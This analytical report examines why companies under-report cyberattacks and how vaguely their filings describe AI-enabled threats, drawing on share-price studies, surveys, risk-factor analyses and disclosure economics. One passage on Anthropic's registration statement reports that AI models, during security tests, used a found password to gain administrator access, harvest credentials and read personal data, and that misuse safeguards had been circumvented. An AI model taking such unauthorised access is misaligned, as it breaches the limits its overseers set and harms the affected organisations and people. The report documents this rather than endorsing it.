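For H, Amir and colleagues use the average fall after withheld attacks, 3.56%. They can't observe the threshold, but if the costs of disclosed attacks are spread evenly between zero and the threshold, the threshold is twice the average of those costs, or 1.44%. Dividing 1.44 by 3.56 gives 40%.

In the model, if investors think there is a 2% chance that a company that has reported no attack is hiding one, its silence lowers its value by 0.07%, and its managers will hide any attack that costs more than that. Since investors rarely have reason to suspect a particular company, the paper concludes that voluntary disclosure is rare.

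The estimate varies considerably with the assumptions. It is 45% using three-day price changes, 69% using the costs that companies published, and at least 20% without the assumption that costs are evenly spread. The calculation also assumes that every disclosure was voluntary, but a company that was legally required to notify its customers, or that expected the news to leak, would have disclosed the attack regardless of what investors suspected. The gap in share prices is a more reliable finding than this estimate.

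### Damage, or a penalty for hiding?

Share prices may fall further when a hidden attack comes to light because investors learn about the managers as well as the attack. Amir and colleagues tested this with 38 companies that had published the cost of their attacks. In the first three days, the shares of companies that had hidden an attack fell about 2.3 percentage points more than the published cost explains. Over 30 days the extra fall was 2.8 points, but with so few companies it could be due to chance.

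When outsiders revealed an attack more than two weeks after the company learned of it, the company's share price fell 4.83% over the following month, against 1.30% when they revealed it sooner. Companies that waited at least two weeks and then announced the attack themselves suffered no comparable fall. Investors seem to forgive delay if the company discloses the attack itself. But companies may also hide their worst attacks longest, which would also produce larger falls after longer delays when outsiders reveal the attacks.

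To separate the two effects, the researchers used each company's state of incorporation, since 25 states required companies to tell the attorney general about certain breaches. Companies incorporated in those states withheld 11.8% of attacks, against 19.0% elsewhere. On this test, hiding an attack does not by itself lower the share price, but the result is too unstable to rely on because the estimated effect is strongly positive over three days and negative over thirty. State notification laws also generally protect a state's residents wherever the company is incorporated, so the place of incorporation is a poor guide to a company's duties.

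The 47 attacks in the sample may also be more severe than hidden attacks that nobody ever found, because outsiders are more likely to notice large attacks. In 2013, for example, customers and card companies exposed the theft of 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target. Amir and colleagues' results held after they corrected for differences between industries in how often attacks become public, but this correction doesn't address whether severe attacks become public more often than mild ones within an industry.

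In that exercise, which used data Verizon had collected from more than 70 organisations, the public knew of about 38% of breaches in the information industry. This was about eight times the average across industries, which must therefore be near 5%. That average is far below the Dutch 40% partly because it counts only attacks that the public could link to a named company. Many of Verizon's cases also involve private companies, which have no public shareholders to tell.

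Companies that withheld attacks had fewer people watching them closely, with about ten analysts following them on average, against fourteen for companies that disclosed. The withholding companies had also reported more weaknesses in their financial controls. Companies whose top executives held more shares and options relative to their salaries withheld 33% of attacks, against 23% at other companies. The attacks they withheld were more severe than those they disclosed, while at the other companies the withheld and disclosed attacks were about equally severe. This fits the models' assumption that managers hide news to protect the share price.

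According to *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, a summary of the paper on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, companies usually justify silence by calling an attack immaterial, but the true reason is probably litigation, which follows disclosure almost automatically. A company that hides an attack will face much the same lawsuits if the attack comes to light and none if it doesn't, so the risk of being sued gives it little reason to disclose. Some managers also profit from the delay. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading in the withheld cases, and less of it where state law clearly required managers to report attacks.

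### Bad news late, or on a busy day

Managers delay other kinds of bad news too. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, reasoned that if managers release good news as it arrives but withhold bad news until they no longer can, investors will already know much of the good news when the company announces it, while bad news will surprise them more. Prices should therefore move further on bad news, and the researchers found that they do. This evidence is indirect, since investors might simply react more strongly to bad news, but it is consistent with the evidence on cyberattacks.

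A company that announces an attack can still choose the day. In *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, Foerderer and Schuetz (2022) compared the dates of US breach announcements from 2008 to 2018 with how crowded the business news was each day, as measured from the *Wall Street Journal*. They used only crowding that companies could have predicted, since companies can't plan around news they don't foresee. When predictable crowding was one standard deviation higher, companies announced 4.44% more breaches. The pattern was stronger for severe breaches, breaches with internal causes, and breaches that exposed health records or login details.

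An increase of 4.44% is modest, so companies probably don't time most announcements this way. The benefit of good timing is large, though. The median company lost $347 million in market value after announcing a breach on a day of average crowding, compared with $85 million on a day one standard deviation more crowded.

A company that discloses an attack can choose a day when investors are distracted, whereas a hacker who reveals one has no reason to. Part of the gap between the 0.72% fall in share price for disclosed attacks and the 3.56% fall for withheld ones may therefore reflect how much attention investors were paying, and the disclosed attacks may have done more damage than the share prices suggest.

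### Silence inside the company

A company's security staff may know about an attack when its board does not, but the models assume that the company as a whole either knows or doesn't. In a 2025 survey by the security company VikingCloud, covered by Cybersecurity Dive, 48% of 200 security leaders in the US, the UK and Ireland had not reported a material incident to their executives or board in the past year. The main reasons were fear of financial or reputational harm if the incident became public or brought in regulators (44%) and fear of punishment by leaders (40%).

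Infosecurity Magazine reports a similar result from a 2023 survey of 400 IT and security leaders for Keeper Security, which also sells security products. Respondents said that 41% of attacks went unreported to internal leadership and 48% to the authorities. A quarter of those who did not tell leadership thought that leadership would not care. The reasons for not telling the authorities included fear of repercussions (43%), harm to the brand (36%) and forgetting (32%).

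These percentages deserve little weight. Both companies sell protection against the problem they were measuring. Scott Kimpel, a partner at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, objected that VikingCloud had not defined "material cybersecurity incident", and that under many companies' plans, incidents go to the board only in very limited circumstances. VikingCloud didn't ask whether respondents worked for listed companies, so the survey can't show how many broke a disclosure rule. A third of respondents forgot to report incidents, so those incidents can't all have been serious. The surveys are better evidence of why people hide attacks than of how often they do. It is believable that someone whose job was to prevent an attack would fear punishment.

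If a security chief doesn't tell senior executives about a serious attack, they can truthfully tell investors that they know of none. In Dye's model, uninformed companies like this one make it easier for others to withhold bad news, because investors can't tell the two groups apart.

### Investigations that leave no report

After a serious attack, a company usually hires specialists to investigate, often through a lawyer. In US law, attorney-client privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product rule protects documents prepared for a lawsuit. Both may cover the work of specialists hired by the lawyer. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) cites a statement by the security firm CrowdStrike that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020. The paper also draws on interviews with 69 lawyers, investigators,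 insurers and others between 2020 and 2022.

A court ruling had just made this protection much less certain. In 2019 an intruder stole data on 100 million customers of the bank Capital One. The bank's law firm brought in the security firm Mandiant, whose report explained where the defences had failed and how to repair them. Customers sued, and in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give them the report, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been much different if no lawsuit had been expected. The court noted that technical staff and managers had received copies, and that the bank had a retainer with Mandiant before the breach. A retainer gets a victim help sooner, but after this ruling it also weakens the victim's claim to keep the findings private.

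Many lawyers responded by avoiding written reports. All 23 lawyers interviewed by Schwarcz and colleagues said they did not always ask for one, and about half routinely told investigators not to write one. One lawyer received a written report in about 75% of cases before the ruling and in at most 25% afterwards. An investigator said that lawyers requested a formal report in under 5% of cases, because it would have to list all the client's mistakes. Lawyers were more willing to allow a report when the client had been well defended, so companies have the best documentation of the attacks that reflect least badly on them.

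When nobody writes the findings down, the company may lose them. Employees leave, spoken advice gets garbled on its way through a lawyer, and IT managers have no document to support a request for a bigger budget. Outsiders learn less too, because lawyers often refuse to share written material with insurers, regulators or the police. A later disclosure duty could not recover an analysis that nobody wrote.

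The same lawyers also influence what companies record about their exposure. Courts rarely protect the results of tests that a company commissions before any attack, so some lawyers tone them down, and one told the testers to leave a damning assessment in draft. However, most interviewees thought companies seldom skipped such tests for legal reasons, because the benefit outweighs the risk of a lawsuit. This is some evidence that disclosure duties would not lead companies to avoid testing, although these companies faced only the chance that a court would see the results, not a duty to publish them.

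Schwarcz and colleagues say that interviews can't establish how common these practices are. The pressure behind them has probably grown since. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* reports that lawsuits after breaches have increased dramatically since 2020, along with challenges to the secrecy of investigators' reports. The law firm suggests the reason may be a California privacy law that lets plaintiffs claim $100 to $750 per affected person.

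### What gets companies to speak

In *The Influences of Public and Institutional Pressure on Firms' Cybersecurity Disclosures*, D'Arcy and Basoglu (2022) studied 678 publicly known breaches at 381 listed US companies between 2005 and 2018. They counted the words related to cybersecurity in each company's 8-K filings, and measured public attention by the rise in Google searches for the company in the four days from the breach announcement.

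Companies wrote more about cybersecurity in years when they had a breach, and even more when the breach drew public attention. Attention had a clear effect only for breaches by outsiders, not for those with internal causes, such as an employee exposing data by accident. D'Arcy and Basoglu suggest that the public blames companies less for an outside attack, so they feel safer talking about it.

Breaches at other companies in the same industry had the opposite effect. For each breach at a peer, a company with no breach of its own wrote about 0.08 fewer words a year about cybersecurity, against an average of two. The researchers think such companies are distancing themselves from a troubled industry. Companies that had suffered an outside attack themselves tended to disclose more when peers were breached. Jung and Kwon's version of the silence model suggests that unbreached companies should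 disclose more too, because investors who see several victims in an industry should grow suspicious of the rest and so force them to speak. But the finding for unbreached companies is weak. It loses statistical significance in the main test for the years after 2011, and a company without a breach may simply have little to say.

Word count is also a loose measure of candour, because it includes general warnings and updates on attacks already known. D'Arcy and Basoglu cite earlier work that found only five 8-K filings between 2005 and 2014 made solely to reveal a new breach. Public pressure thus mostly makes companies say more about attacks that are already public, and may do little to reveal hidden ones.

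### What this implies for AI-enabled attacks

These studies don't separate AI-enabled attacks from others. The US attacks date from 2010–2015, and the Dutch estimates end in 2023 and are broken down by company size. AI appears only as a concern in VikingCloud's survey, where 51% of the security leaders named AI-driven phishing as a top concern, up from 22% a year earlier. Multiplying the 289 cases in *AI Hacking Incidents* by the Dutch ratio would be a mistake, because that dataset includes only published cases worldwide, while the Dutch lists include cases known only to the police and response companies.

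Firms' reasons for silence also apply to AI-enabled threats, though more strongly to some than to others. Losses to deepfake calls are the easiest to hide. The attackers may not steal customer data, so notification laws often don't apply. No gang posts the victim's name, and only the company and its bank have the evidence. An automated intrusion is harder to hide when the same AI agents have attacked hundreds of other companies, because a researcher or the AI model's developer may notice the whole campaign. The break-ins of September 2026 became public this way.

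Cheap attacks also reach more small companies, which were the least likely to report in the Dutch data. Many of these companies have no listed shares, so the evidence from stock prices doesn't apply to them. The shortage of responders in October 2026 makes attacks even harder to count, because response companies don't record the victims they turn away.

Growing alarm could instead lead listed companies to disclose more. If hidden attacks cost 3.56% of a company's value on average, and investors raise their estimate of the chance that a quiet company is hiding one from 2% to 10%, silence lowers its value by 0.36% instead of 0.07%. Managers would then disclose some attacks they would once have hidden, but in the model they still hide the costly ones.

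Researchers could in principle extend capture-recapture to AI-enabled attacks by adding AI developers' misuse records to the lists from the police and response companies. The method would miss attackers who run freely downloadable models on their own computers, because no developer logs what they do.

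## How much do company filings reveal about AI risk?

Counts of attacks cover past harm, but US securities law also requires companies to write about possible future harm. Item 105 of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's rules on filings, requires companies registered with the SEC to describe their material risks. They do this in the Risk Factors section of their annual report, Form 10-K, which runs to about 13 pages in recent Fortune 500 filings, according to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025). A company that misstates a material risk, or misleads by describing only part of it, may face an SEC case or a shareholder lawsuit. The section is therefore a natural place for outsiders to start looking for a company's exposure to AI-enabled threats.

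### Why the duty invites boilerplate

Suppose a company's lawyers are deciding whether to add a sentence about deepfake payment fraud to a filing. If they leave it out and a fraudster later succeeds, shareholders can argue that the managers concealed the risk. Nobody sues over a warning about fraud that never happens, so the lawyers include the sentence whether the company's payment controls are good or bad.

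The lawyers must also decide how specific to make the warning. "One finance manager can release $5 million after a phone call" would help investors, but it would also help fraudsters and plaintiffs. A general warning such as "Criminals may use AI to defraud us" wouldn't help either group, and it usually satisfies Item 105, which doesn't require an estimate of how likely a loss is or how large it would be. Once competitors print the same warning, it doesn't lower the firm's share price, because investors can't infer anything from a warning that every company gives.

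The result is boilerplate, text so general that it would fit almost any company. Adams and Moore (2025), in *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?*, describe it as text that companies reuse each year because managers and lawyers have already screened it. The SEC has discouraged it for years. Its 2011 guidance explained that the existing duty to disclose material risks covered cybersecurity, and both that guidance and a 2018 expansion called for specific information. In 2024 the SEC asked companies to disclose the AI risks particular to them. It has declined to write disclosure rules for AI, so the test is still whether a risk is material.

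### How many companies mention AI as a risk

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 10-K filings, from over 7,000 companies, for terms such as "machine learning" and "deepfake". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% in filings for 2020 to 43% in filings for 2024. The 2024 share was about seven times the 2022 share. Of 385 matches that the researchers checked by hand, only two had nothing to do with AI.

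Large companies moved faster. The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, found that the share of S&P 500 companies reporting AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Vien (2025), in *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI*, gives 58% for 2024, and The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* puts the share at 83% by December 2025. The 72% and the 43% come mostly from the same season of filings, so the gap probably reflects company size. Disclosure also rose clearly after 2023 among members of the S&P Europe 350, according to The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026).

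In the US, 26% of companies mention AI among their risks but not in the description of their business. Many of them seem worried about how other people will use AI. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues closely read the risk factors of 20 such companies, and 12 warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

### How often attacks and fraud appear

Those 20 companies belonged to a sample of 50, which also included the ten largest US technology companies and 20 chosen at random. Two researchers sorted 444 sentences about AI risk by subject. Legal risks came first, averaging 11 sentences per filing, followed by competition with 8. Cyberattacks, fraud and all other harms to society together averaged 5.

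Two studies from October 2026 cover more companies. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) draws on 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK, where the law also requires companies to describe their principal risks. A keyword filter picked out 24,189 passages about AI. A language model then labelled each one, for example as a description of the company's own use of AI or as a warning, and sorted the warnings into ten kinds of risk.

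Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, looked beyond annual reports. They gathered 539 public documents, including AI principles and governance frameworks, from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. A language model marked each passage that acknowledged any of 24 risks from AI, such as discrimination, fraud or loss of privacy, and people reviewed every classification.

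| Study | Sample | AI-related cyberattacks | AI-related fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | 50 US companies, filings for 2024 | 54% | 10% |
| Jaworski and Sutton | UK annual reports published in 2025 | 26% | No separate category |
| Saeri and colleagues | 100 largest companies worldwide, early 2026 | 35% | 29% |
| Saeri and colleagues | 1,000 largest companies worldwide (estimate) | 16% | 11% |

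The 54% is high because the researchers drew their sample from filings that already discussed AI risk. Among the 20 companies chosen at random, 11 mentioned cyberattacks. If the same proportion holds for all US companies that mention AI risk, about a quarter of US companies warned of AI-assisted attacks in their filings for 2024, close to the UK figure. For the S&P 500 in 2025, Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, reports 20%, compared with 38% for damage to reputation.

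These warnings are spreading quickly. By April, months before Black October, Jaworski and Sutton had collected 339 UK reports for 2026. Of these, 53% linked AI to cybersecurity, a larger share than for any other kind of risk.

Fraud gets much less attention. Only 5 of the 50 US companies mentioned AI-enabled fraud, and none of the ten technology giants did. Saeri and colleagues report higher figures, but these include companies worried about the misuse of their own AI products, and the cyberattack category also covers weapons. Companies that supply computing power for AI were more likely than the rest to acknowledge that category (52%), perhaps partly for this reason.

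Saeri and colleagues also found that 32% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged none of the 24 risks, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. These figures are compatible with the 83% for the S&P 500. Many of the world's largest companies file nothing with the SEC, and a company that mentions only the cost of AI regulation would probably be counted as acknowledging none of the risks, because the study's list consists of harms that AI can do.

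### How specific the warnings are

Jaworski and Sutton's model also graded each passage for detail. The lowest grade went to text that could appear in any report, such as "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business". The middle grade went to text that named a particular area of risk, such as compliance with AI regulation. For the top grade, a company had to explain how the harm would arise and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. A company would earn the top grade by writing that it had set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a stated date.

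In 2025, 643 of 1,561 UK reports (41.2%) mentioned AI as a risk, up from 2.8% in 2020. Only 67 reports (4.3% of the total) earned the top grade. About 11% of the reports that mentioned AI risk did so only in boilerplate, and most of the rest named an area of risk without giving details.

The 4.3% figure probably understates the share of reports that contain something concrete. Each report received the grade given to most of its passages, so a report with one detailed paragraph on deepfake fraud and four vague ones counted as vague. The ten risk categories are also rough, because the model's sorting agreed poorly with a human reader's. The model was much better at the simpler task of recognising risks. Of the passages it labelled as risks, 82% were risks, and it found 97% of those that a human had marked.

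Jaworski and Sutton suggest several reasons for the vagueness. Boards may not yet understand the risk well enough to be specific, may mention AI mainly to look alert, or may fear the legal and market consequences of detail. If inexperience were the main reason, the share of detailed warnings should rise as companies learn, but since 2023 it has stayed near 10% of the reports that mention AI risk. This is only weak evidence against inexperience, because each year many companies write about AI risk for the first time.

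Even general disclosures can show outsiders something about shared weaknesses. In 2025, 19% of UK reports named an AI supplier or indicated that the company relied on one, most often Microsoft (98 reports), followed by Google (47), Amazon (42) and OpenAI (38). That is too few disclosures for a regulator to map an industry's dependence on one AI developer. Still, companies were far more concrete about their suppliers than about their risks, perhaps because naming a supplier does them little harm.

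### Setting incidents against warnings

A vague warning might still be accurate, so it helps to check what companies had written before something went wrong. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) did this for AI incidents in *Whose Risks Count?*. They used three public databases to compile 9,001 incidents since 2016 in which an AI system had caused harm, and identified the companies that had supplied or used the system. They collected 18,229 SEC filings by 328 of these companies. Two language models sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 kinds of risk, and a human coder agreed closely with the main model on samples of each.

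For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from before and after the event. The results were as follows:

- In 950 cases (50%), the company mentioned that kind of risk neither before the incident nor in its next report.
- In 845 cases (44.5%), it had already mentioned the risk and continued to do so.
- In 99 cases (5.2%), it mentioned the risk only afterwards.
- In 7 cases, it mentioned the risk beforehand and then dropped it.

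In their filings, companies had covered the kind of risk involved in 67% of system failures (errors by AI systems and attacks on them), but in only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned about the first kind of harm but never mentioned the second.

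The companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, less than 2%. Where they had already warned of the risk, they usually left the passage alone or changed it in ways unrelated to the incident. Only 23 incidents led a company to add text that referred to the technology, product or harm involved.

This study covers harm from a company's own AI, so it is indirect evidence about attacks by others. A company that loses money to a deepfake call neither supplied nor used the AI, so the researchers would not match the loss to its filings. In both cases, though, companies write about harm when it costs them money through lawsuits, fines or lost sales. A company loses money directly from an intrusion, so it has more reason to warn investors about intrusions than about disinformation. It has less reason to mention what the same intrusion would cost its customers.

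Companies did not mention fraud at all in 42% of the relevant cases. Most of those cases involved outsiders misusing a company's AI system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook, and the people who fell for the scams, rather than the companies, bore the loss.

Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents to warnings generously, counting any mention of the right kind of risk. Almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. The share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but these general sentences also became more common in filings over that period, so some of the improvement may come from boilerplate.

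### Do warnings predict attacks?

A warning helps investors only if exposed companies give it more often than others do. Suppose 10% of companies will suffer a serious attack next year. If 40% of those companies warn of cyber risk and only 10% of the others do, a company that warns has a 31% chance of suffering one. If lawyers then persuade nearly everyone to add the warning, so that 95% of future victims and 85% of the others include it, the chance falls to 11%, and investors learn almost nothing from the warnings even though they are all true.

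The SEC's 2011 guidance seems to have led companies to write more about cyber risk while making that text less informative. Adams and Moore review a 2018 study by Li, No and Wang, who found that companies with longer passages on cyber risk went on to report more incidents. The link weakened once the guidance had prompted companies to write about cyber risk whether or not they were particularly exposed. An SEC request for AI risk factors from every company could easily have the same effect.

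Companies' warnings may still differ in wording even when nearly every company has one. In a 2023 study that Adams and Moore also describe, Florackis and co-authors used filings from 2007 to 2018 to measure how closely each company's risk factors resembled those of companies that had suffered major attacks. Companies with a closer resemblance earned higher stock returns on average, as expected if investors demand compensation for holding riskier shares. But the measure may also reflect other traits these companies share, such as being in the technology industry.

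Adams and Moore studied 61 US-listed companies that suffered ransomware attacks between 2018 and 2021. They sorted 7,681 statements about cybersecurity, from 314 annual reports, into warnings, defences, responses to incidents and damage. In the year before the attack, 98% of the companies warned of cyber risk, with a median of 11 statements each. Only 57% described any defences, and the median company wrote a single sentence about them. The study included only victims, so it can't show whether they warned more than other companies. But because 98% of victims gave a warning, a reader can't learn much from seeing one in a report.

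The attacks changed the filings less than one might expect. In the year of the attack, 87% of companies described damage from cyber incidents, but only 55% described any response to one. A quarter of the 61 companies never used the word "ransomware" in any report. Peng and Li, whom Adams and Moore cite, likewise found that companies wrote more after an incident but saw no sign that the quality improved.

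There is some evidence that investors use risk factors. Campbell and co-authors found in 2014 that share prices and other market measures reflected the content of risk factors after publication, though they added that critics who want better risk factors could still be right. Allmendinger and colleagues cite work by Jiang and co-authors showing that stock prices react less to an AI incident when the company had disclosed the risk beforehand. Investors had probably already allowed for it. Specific wording may therefore help a company when bad news arrives, but the company faces the drawbacks of that wording immediately.

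### Anthropic's ninety pages

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its registration statement, which a company files with the SEC before it first sells shares to the public. The risk factors take up more than 90 pages, about a third of the filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's equivalent document. Reading the section at an ordinary speed would take almost five hours.

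Some company filings are unusually concrete about AI risk. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one case a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and read an individual's personal information. An ordinary risk factor would state only that safeguards might fail, but Anthropic wrote that its safeguards against misuse "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports.

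Mowshowitz (2026) is less impressed in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document. He finds much of it repetitive and thinks Anthropic plays down the danger of its technology to sound like a normal company. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that harms to other people appear only as possible costs to Anthropic. This follows from the materiality standard, which is based on what matters to investors, and it matches what Allmendinger and colleagues found in other companies' filings. Chakravorti has an interest in the argument, since he runs a register of AI harms and wants companies to publish a second statement about risks to the public.

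He also points out that Anthropic lists its own candour as a risk, because its public statements about AI "may be used against us in litigation". Few companies admit so openly that disclosure can harm them. Anthropic may have accepted that risk because it had more to lose by omitting something from a document that thousands of new shareholders would rely on. Anthropic is also unusual because AI is its whole business. A retailer or a hospital chain has no such reason to write at length about AI, although hackers with AI agents may be just as interested in attacking it.

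### Three meanings of a missing warning

A company that doesn't mention AI-enabled threats may not be exposed to them, may not be aware of them, or may have decided not to disclose them.

"Not exposed" includes companies for which the loss would be too small to matter to investors. A $20 million payment to a fraudster could ruin a small manufacturer but would be immaterial to Apple. Allmendinger and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why Apple and Amazon had rarely warned of the kinds of risk behind their AI incidents. But low exposure is a poor explanation for many other companies' silence. Saeri and colleagues compared companies' statements with 272 AI risk experts' judgements of how vulnerable each sector was. Among the 100 largest companies, 56% of those in sectors "extremely vulnerable" to AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons acknowledged the risk, against 23% in moderately vulnerable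 sectors. Warnings do follow exposure to some extent, but 44% of the companies in the most vulnerable sectors gave none.

Smaller companies may not disclose AI risk because they are unaware of it. In 2025, 58% of reports from companies on the London Stock Exchange's Main Market mentioned AI risk, against 6% from AIM, its market for smaller companies. Cheap automated attacks reach small companies too, so lower exposure can't explain the whole gap. AIM companies follow lighter governance rules and have fewer people to assess such risks. Large companies may also lack awareness. The Conference Board found that only 2.7% of S&P 500 directors had disclosed expertise in AI in 2025, compared with 27% in cybersecurity.

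Some companies know more about AI risks than they acknowledge. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described measures to reduce AI risks but only 68 acknowledged any of the 24 risks, so at least three described precautions without acknowledging any of them. Companies that did both rarely linked a measure to a particular risk, so a reader can't tell, for example, whether a bank's AI committee has ever discussed deepfake payment fraud.

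A company that isn't exposed to AI-enabled threats needs no new duty to disclose, and one that is unaware of its exposure needs to investigate before it has anything to disclose. A stricter disclosure rule could bring out information only from a company that knows and keeps quiet. Jaworski and Sutton conclude that reading the filings alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Saeri and colleagues emailed 173 of the companies they studied to invite corrections and missing documents, and 16 replied.

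## Why not leave disclosure to investors, insurers and customers?

Vague filings alone don't justify a stricter law. Shareholders, insurers and customers have reasons to find out how exposed a company is, and each can penalize a company that doesn't tell them. A legal duty to disclose is worth having only if these groups would otherwise miss information that is worth more than it costs to produce.

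### The case against a mandate

A company that sells shares gets a lower price if investors have to guess what it is worth. Its managers should therefore keep disclosing until the next piece of information would cost more to publish than it would add to the price. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two American legal scholars, set out an influential version of this argument in 1984. If the argument holds, a regulator can demand only what companies would have published anyway or what isn't worth publishing.

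Managers also deal with the same investors repeatedly, so they risk damaging their reputations as well as being sued. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Perils of Excessive Mandatory Disclosure* concludes that stricter enforcement and public exposure might discipline them better than new disclosure duties. This argument is more convincing for false statements than for silence, because a company that has never described its payment controls hasn't lied about them.

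One company's disclosure sometimes prompts others in its industry to follow. After Citibank reported how many of its Third World loans were in default, other banks made similar announcements (Dye and Sridharan, 1995, *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics*). Banks can be expected to know which borrowers have stopped paying, so staying silent would have looked bad. Investors can't assume that a company has measured its exposure to AI-enabled threats, so its silence may not look bad. D'Arcy and Basoglu also found that breaches at peers didn't make unbreached companies write more.

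A mandate costs money even when it works. Lawyers have to draft and check each statement, and security staff can't repair servers while they are supplying the facts. Companies may also respond by cutting their voluntary disclosures. Smith warns in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 4* that this could leave investors with no more information than before, or even less.

Private disclosure avoids some of the problems of public disclosure. An insurer can ask, before it sells a policy, whether two people must approve every large payment. A lender can require prompt notice of serious incidents as a condition of a loan, and a business customer can write a deadline for reporting them into a supply contract. The information stays between the two parties, so it gives little help to attackers or plaintiffs and can be far more detailed than a public filing.

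Publishing companies' exposure could even eliminate part of the insurance market. Suppose half of a group of companies have old servers that will cost each of them 20 on average, the other half have sound ones, and nobody knows which are which. An insurer can cover each company for 10. Once the facts are public, companies with old servers must pay 20 and the others nothing, so no company can insure against turning out to be one of the weak ones. Smith gives the classic example of disclosing who has a disease before anyone has bought health insurance. The economist Jack Hirshleifer made this argument in 1971. It is weaker for exposure, because a company can replace its servers and a premium of 20 gives it a good reason to.

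### What private bargains leave out

Disclosure often benefits people who have no dealings with the company, but the argument for leaving it to the market assumes that only the company and those it deals with benefit. If a bank reveals that fraudsters cloned its finance director's voice, and which check stopped the payment, other banks can test their own checks and investors can revise their estimates for the whole industry. These benefits are an externality, because they go to others and the bank ignores them when deciding whether to disclose.

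Suppose an industry has ten companies, and disclosing what it knows about its exposure costs each company 6. Disclosure gains the company 2 through a better share price and gives each of the other nine useful information worth 1. The total benefit is 2 + 9 = 11, which is more than the cost. The table below shows one company's net result, depending on what the other nine do.

| | Other nine stay silent | Other nine disclose |
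|---|---|---|
| It discloses | 2 − 6 = −4 | 2 + 9 − 6 = 5 |
| It stays silent | 0 | 9 |

Whatever the others do, the company is better off by 4 if it stays silent. The same is true for all ten, so nobody discloses, although each would gain 5 if they all did. An agreement among them wouldn't last without enforcement, since each could break it and raise its gain from 5 to 9. With only five companies, the total benefit of each disclosure would be 2 + 4 = 6, equal to its cost, so a mandate would gain nothing.

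An insurer could solve part of this problem. If one insurer covers six of the ten companies and bears their losses, a disclosure by one client is worth 2 + 5 = 7 to the insurer and its clients together, so they would gain by arranging it. But the insurer has no reason to tell the other four companies, and for an insurer with only three clients in the industry, the total would be 4, which is too little to justify arranging disclosure. The more of an industry an insurer covers, the more it gains from collecting this information, but the more a shared flaw could cost it. An insurer also has little reason to collect information about losses that its policies exclude. If it doesn't cover deepfake fraud, it saves nothing by learning which clients are easy to deceive.

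Private channels also duplicate work. Smith describes a 1985 model by Douglas Diamond in which many investors each pay to find out the same thing, although the company could have produced the information once for all of them. Suppliers similarly repeat work when they answer a separate security questionnaire from every large customer. Smith is unsure that this duplication justifies regulation, because diversified investors would vote for disclosure themselves to avoid the waste. Customers would benefit in the same way, but they have no vote.

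### When a rule helps

In a 1990 paper, Dye compared voluntary disclosure with the best possible mandate for firms whose cash flows are related. The two sometimes coincide, which makes a mandate unnecessary. Whether they do depends on factors including the kind of externality, how closely the firms' cash flows move together, and how much weight the regulator gives to existing shareholders relative to outside investors.

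*Forcing Firms to Talk* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 2000) models what a regulator could achieve. The owners of two firms want to sell to buyers who would value the firms more highly than they do. Each owner learns his own firm's value but can't reveal it directly. Before he learns it, he can pay for a public signal, such as an audited report, and a more precise signal costs more. The firms' values are related, so buyers can also learn something about one firm from a signal about the other.

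Buyers worry that an owner who accepts their price is selling because the firm is worth less than it looks. More precise information about the firm's value reduces this worry and makes a sale more likely. But a little information barely helps, and at first the benefit grows faster than the precision. Owners therefore tend to disclose either a lot or almost nothing, and a small change in the cost of disclosure can switch their choice.

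The same effect can make each owner's best choice depend on what the others do. In the ten-company example, suppose disclosure brings a company 2 when its rivals are silent but 7 when they all disclose, because investors can then compare them. No company wants to disclose first, since 2 is less than 6, but once they all disclose, none wants to stop, since 7 is more than 6. A rule that sets a minimum level of disclosure would therefore move companies out of silence, and they would have no reason to go back. In the original example, by contrast, a company always prefers silence, so the regulator would have to enforce the rule for as long as it wanted the information.

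Admati and Pfleiderer found that a minimum disclosure requirement improves matters only in some cases. It helps least when disclosure is expensive or when one firm's information reveals little about others. Costs also differ between companies in ways a regulator can't easily see. Suppose that five of the ten companies can disclose for 6 each, while the other five have no security staff and must hire consultants, at a cost of 18 each. If all ten must disclose, the benefits come to 110 and the costs to 30 + 90 = 120, a net loss of 10. If only the five low-cost companies had to disclose, the industry would gain 25. But if the regulator exempted companies with high costs, the low-cost companies would have an incentive to claim high costs too.

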